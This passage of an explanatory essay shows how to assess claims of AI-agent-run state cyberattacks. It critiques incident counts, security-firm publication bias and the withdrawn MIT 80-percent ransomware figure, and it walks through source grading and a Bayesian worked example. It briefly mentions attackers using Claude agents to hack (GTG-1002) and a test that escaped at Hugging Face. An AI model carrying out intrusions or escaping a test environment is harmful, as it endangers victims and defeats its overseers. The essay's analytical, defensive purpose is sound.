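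EuRepoC's live page, *Major Cyber Incidents*, is more current and listed 4,533 incidents by 5 June 2026. It showed none for June and ranked the month's volume as low, as expected five days in. EuRepoC marks the last twelve months as incomplete because reports arrive late, so anyone using the raw count to look for an effect of AI in 2026 could find an apparent fall in attacks.

The main difficulty is that EuRepoC tracks operations ["of political implication"](https://eurepoc.eu) from open sources, so it can record only what somebody has published about AI. Waiting for late reports won't fix this. If a ministry never learned that an agent had been in its network, or chose not to say so, EuRepoC's coders can't add it.

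The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that concentrates on AI, but it covers possible harms as well as actual ones. One entry, OECD's *Irish Cybersecurity Leaders Warn of AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks* (2026), describes officials telling Ireland's parliament that states and criminals could soon automate attacks. According to its AI-generated summary, "no incidents have occurred yet". Another, OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026), summarises a CrowdStrike report of an 89 percent rise in such attacks. Since an entry can cover no attacks or an unstated number of them, counting entries measures news about AI and hacking more than hacking itself.

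| Count | One unit is | Missing for a rate of agent-run state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 832 | A banned account with enough detail to classify | State links; victims; other companies' models |
| Google's 22 | A zero-day that attackers used in August | Any record of AI; attacks through known flaws |
| EuRepoC's 4,533 | A politically relevant incident that someone reported | Unreported incidents; AI use that nobody disclosed |
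| OECD entries | A news event about harm or possible harm from AI | A consistent link between entries and attacks |

Adding the counts together wouldn't give a meaningful total, because they use different units and nobody knows how much they overlap. One campaign could appear as several accounts at Anthropic, two zero-days at Google, one incident at EuRepoC and a dozen news stories.

### Which victims the reports leave out

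Most of what outsiders know about state hacking comes from security firms. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examines what those firms choose to publish, using 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from firms and 71 from independent research centres.

They argue that public reports are mainly marketing for paid services. A firm can't easily prove that its protection works, so it demonstrates its skill by analysing an impressive attack on an important victim. A researcher at one firm told them that a case needs "something unique", such as a zero-day, to be included in a public report. Dissidents, charities and small newspapers can't afford expensive protection, so firms have little commercial reason to write about attacks on them.

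The results fit this. iGuRu (2020), a Greek technology site, reports that only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13 percent) mentioned threats to civil society, and only 22 focused on them. Most of the independent centres' reports did focus on them. In 2018 one such centre, Citizen Lab in Toronto, was studying abuses of spyware sold only to governments when it found that the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada, was infected with it.

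The 13 percent figure alone doesn't measure the bias, because nobody knows what share of all targeted attacks hit civil society. The independent centres also choose their subjects, and several exist to protect activists, so their reports aren't a neutral comparison. The firms' motive may be less cynical than the marketing explanation suggests. Lenny Zeltser, a security practitioner, told Cybersecurity Dive that firms sometimes stick to what they know best, and that society should look to publicly funded bodies to fill any gap. Whatever the motive, the published cases leave out many of the people governments most want to watch.

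Gaps in what security firms monitor matter more with AI agents, because agents reduce the work needed to spy on many small targets. A state security service that once had enough staff to read the email of twenty exiles might now be able to read the email of two thousand. If so, some of the growth in agent-run spying could be against targets that security firms seldom monitor.

The preference for publishing unusual cases now favors reports of AI-run intrusions. An intrusion run by agents is news, while an identical one run by six people may not be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states carry out 1,000 intrusions in a year and agents run 50 of them. If firms publish 20 percent of the agent-run cases and 4 percent of the others, readers will see 10 agent-run cases and 38 others. Agents would then account for 21 percent of published cases, although they ran only 5 percent of the intrusions.

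Undetected use of agents lowers the published share, but nobody can say whether this effect is larger than the one that raises it. The published share could therefore overstate or understate how common these attacks are.

### The 80 percent that MIT withdrew

In April 2025 a research group at MIT's business school released a working paper that seemed to provide the missing rate, at least for criminals. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) said that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand money. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the company Safe Security.

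The precise figure was 80.83 percent, or 2,272 of 2,811 attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024. A table in the paper lists the number of attacks by each of eight ransomware gangs labeled as users of AI. LockBit has 815, RansomHub 548 and Akira 314, and the eight entries add up to the same 2,272. Siegel and colleagues had therefore counted every attack by those gangs as an AI attack, whether or not AI was involved.

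That would be wrong even if all eight gangs used AI. If they used it in one attack in twenty (an invented figure), the share of AI-driven attacks calculated from the same table would be about 4 percent. The evidence for the labels was also weak. For LockBit, the largest gang, the paper cites a general CISA advisory about the group. Elsewhere it gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both were self-spreading programs from 2017 that followed fixed rules.

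The wording became stronger as the statistic was repeated. Siegel and colleagues attribute the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI" in the body of their paper, but in their summary they write that AI "drives" the attacks. Five months later, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered them and that the statistic was based on comprehensive real-world data.

Security researchers criticised the paper after reading its method. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont, who soon criticised Anthropic's GTG-1002 report as well, called the findings almost complete nonsense. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping WannaCry, mocked the methods. MIT took the paper down and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine.

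The same mistake is easy to make with states. Several Chinese groups have now used ARTEX, and counting all their intrusions as "attacks by AI-enabled state actors" would produce a large but misleading number. Vapor Panda, for example, had been hacking for about five years before CrowdStrike saw it use an agent.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

Without a reliable rate, readers have to judge reports one at a time. Military intelligence services have a simple tool for this, often called the Admiralty code, which grew out of British naval intelligence. An analyst gives the source a letter and the information a number:

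| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Can't be judged | 6 | Can't be judged |

F and 6 aren't the worst grades. A persona that appeared last week is an F, since it has no record to judge.

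The point of having two grades is that a liar sometimes tells the truth and a careful institution sometimes gets things wrong. The grades also belong to individual claims, so one report can earn several. A reasonable grading of some claims in the public record might look like this:

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Handala attacked Stryker | D1 | Stryker confirmed an attack, and the Justice Department supports the link |
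| Handala erased 200,000 systems | D4 | Other estimates are far lower |
| GTG-1002 used Claude agents to hack | B2 | Anthropic could see the accounts, but outsiders can't |
| AI did 80 to 90 percent of GTG-1002's tactical work | B3 | Anthropic never defined the unit |
| AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks | B5 | The count was of gangs' attacks, not of AI use |

Another reader could reasonably move any of these by a grade. The code doesn't say how to combine grades, and "probably true" means different things to different people. The code is mainly useful for keeping a source's reputation from deciding everything. A reader who went by reputation alone would have dismissed Handala and missed a real attack on a hospital supplier, and would have believed MIT's 80 percent figure.

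### Finding where a claim began

A report gets a grade of 1 only if someone with separate evidence confirms it. Ten articles about one CrowdStrike post count as one source, and a government alert that repeats Microsoft's figures does not confirm them.

Counting repetitions as evidence can badly mislead a reader. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10 percent chance, then sees five articles that each seem to double the odds. The odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78 percent. If all five journalists relied on the same post, the odds should have doubled only once, to 2:9, or 18 percent.

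The remedy is to trace each claim back through its sources to a person or organisation that examined evidence such as a log, a server, an account or a broken machine. The ransomware figure traces back from Sivesind to the working paper and then to a table of gangs, but no one in that chain had looked for AI in the 2,272 attacks.

Then it helps to ask what the original observer could see. DIVD, for example, could time the attack on its own network but couldn't see whether a person was directing the agent.

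### Comparing rival explanations

Evidence that fits a claim is worthless if it fits the alternatives equally well. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, recommended in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that analysts first list all the plausible explanations, then test each piece of evidence against every one. He thought analysts otherwise tend to pick a favourite and collect whatever agrees with it.

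For a supposed agent-run attack by a state, the list should usually include:

- a human team using ordinary scripts;
- criminals or hobbyists using the same agent framework;
- a technical fault that somebody has claimed as an attack;
- a real attack by someone other than the group claiming it;
- a test that escaped, as at Hugging Face.

Speed alone is weak evidence that an attack used an AI agent rather than a script. It is stronger evidence if the software meets an unexpected error, writes a note about it and tries something else, because a script is much less likely to do that. Neither observation helps much in identifying who employed the operator.

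### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a country at war has cut off its internet. A persona announces that its AI agents have broken into an electricity company and shut off power to a district, and a news site describes this as a state-sponsored AI attack.

Hacker personas often exaggerate in wartime. If only 10 percent of their claims to have caused an outage at a company turn out to be true, a new claim of this kind has a 10 percent chance of being true before any other evidence is considered. That estimate already takes the hackers' announcement into account, so the announcement can't be counted again as evidence.

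New evidence changes the odds by a fixed rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Satellite images then show the district dark that night. Suppose the chance of such images is 60 percent if the claim is true and 10 percent if it is false, since bombing and faults also cause outages. The images are therefore six times as likely if the claim is true. A drop in internet traffic from the company would have been useless as evidence, because the government had cut off internet access across the whole country.

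Later the company confirms that hackers got in and cut the power. Suppose it would confirm this claim 40 percent of the time if the claim were true and 2 percent of the time if it were false. The confirmation is then 20 times as likely if the claim is true.

| Step | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement alone | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Measured outage | 1 × 6 = 6 to 9 | 40% |
| The company's confirmation | 6 × 20 = 120 to 9 | 93% |
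| An agent did much of the work | 93% × 30% | 28% |
| A state was behind it | 28% × 50% | 14% |

The last two rows use multiplication because the news site's story is true only if every part of it is true. The 30 percent is the chance that an agent did much of the work if the attack was real. The 50 percent is the chance that a state sponsored the attack if it was real and an agent did much of the work.

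The attack on the company therefore very likely happened, but the headline is probably wrong. There is a 79 percent chance that hackers cut the power but at least one of the other two parts is false. If a later article correctly said that the company had confirmed the attack, many readers would also take this as confirmation that AI and a state were involved.

### How the answer moves

Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter:

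| Change | Attack was real | Full story |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 14% |
| Start at 1 percent | 55% | 8% |
| Start at 30 percent | 98% | 15% |
| The outage was public before the persona claimed it | 69% | 10% |
| The company's confirmation is only four times likelier if true | 73% | 11% |
| The company is only repeating the persona's announcement | 40% | 6% |
| Transcripts raise the agent's role to 90 percent | 93% | 42% |
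| Transcripts, and the state's role also rises to 90 percent | 93% | 75% |

More proof of the outage would hardly help, because even if the attack were certain, the probability that the full story is true could be at most 15 percent (30 percent of 50 percent). An investigator who wanted to test the headline claim should look first for transcripts or account records, and then for evidence of who employed the operators.

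Three of the rows concern evidence that isn't independent. The persona may have claimed the outage only after seeing the power go out. In that case the outage would have happened whether or not the persona had done anything, so the images can't count in its favour. A persona that posted details of the attack before the power went out would deserve much more credit.

The company's confirmation may also depend on the outage, because a company that has left a district without power may prefer blaming hackers to admitting that it neglected a transformer. If the outage raises the chance of a false confirmation from 2 to 10 percent, the confirmation is only four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Treating the outage and the confirmation as independent evidence would then put the probability that the claim is true at 93 percent, when it should be 73 percent. If the company's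 spokesman knows of the hack only from the persona's post, the confirmation adds no evidence.

The agent's role and the state's role can also be correlated. In documented cases, the most autonomous attacks have had the weakest links to states. Someone who based a 50 percent estimate for the state's role on a list of all wartime attacks, most of them run by people, might therefore have to lower it for an attack run by an agent. If that estimate drops to 30 percent, the probability of the full story falls to 8 percent.

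The same rule applies to silence. With the original numbers, a company's silence would lower the probability of an attack from 40 to 29 percent. If a censor stopped the company from speaking, silence would be equally likely whether or not an attack had happened, so the probability would stay at 40 percent.

The 14 percent figure comes from invented inputs and looks more exact than it is. With sceptical inputs (a starting probability of 5 percent, factors of 2 and 5, then 15 and 30 percent), the full story comes out below 2 percent. With generous ones (a starting probability of 20 percent, factors of 10 and 40, then 50 and 70 percent), it reaches about 35 percent. But someone who thinks the headline is probably true has to name an input outside even the generous range, and other people can then ask what supports it.

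### Questions to put to any report

- Who examined the evidence first-hand, and what could they see from where they were?
- Does the evidence concern the intrusion, its effect, the agent's share of the work or the state's part in it?
- What does each number count: targets, attempts, accounts, flaws or confirmed victims?
- Do the sources that seem to confirm the claim have evidence of their own?
- Would a script, a human team or a technical fault have left the same traces?
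- Did the attackers claim the damage before or after it became public?
- Who could check the finding, and has the publisher given them enough to do it?
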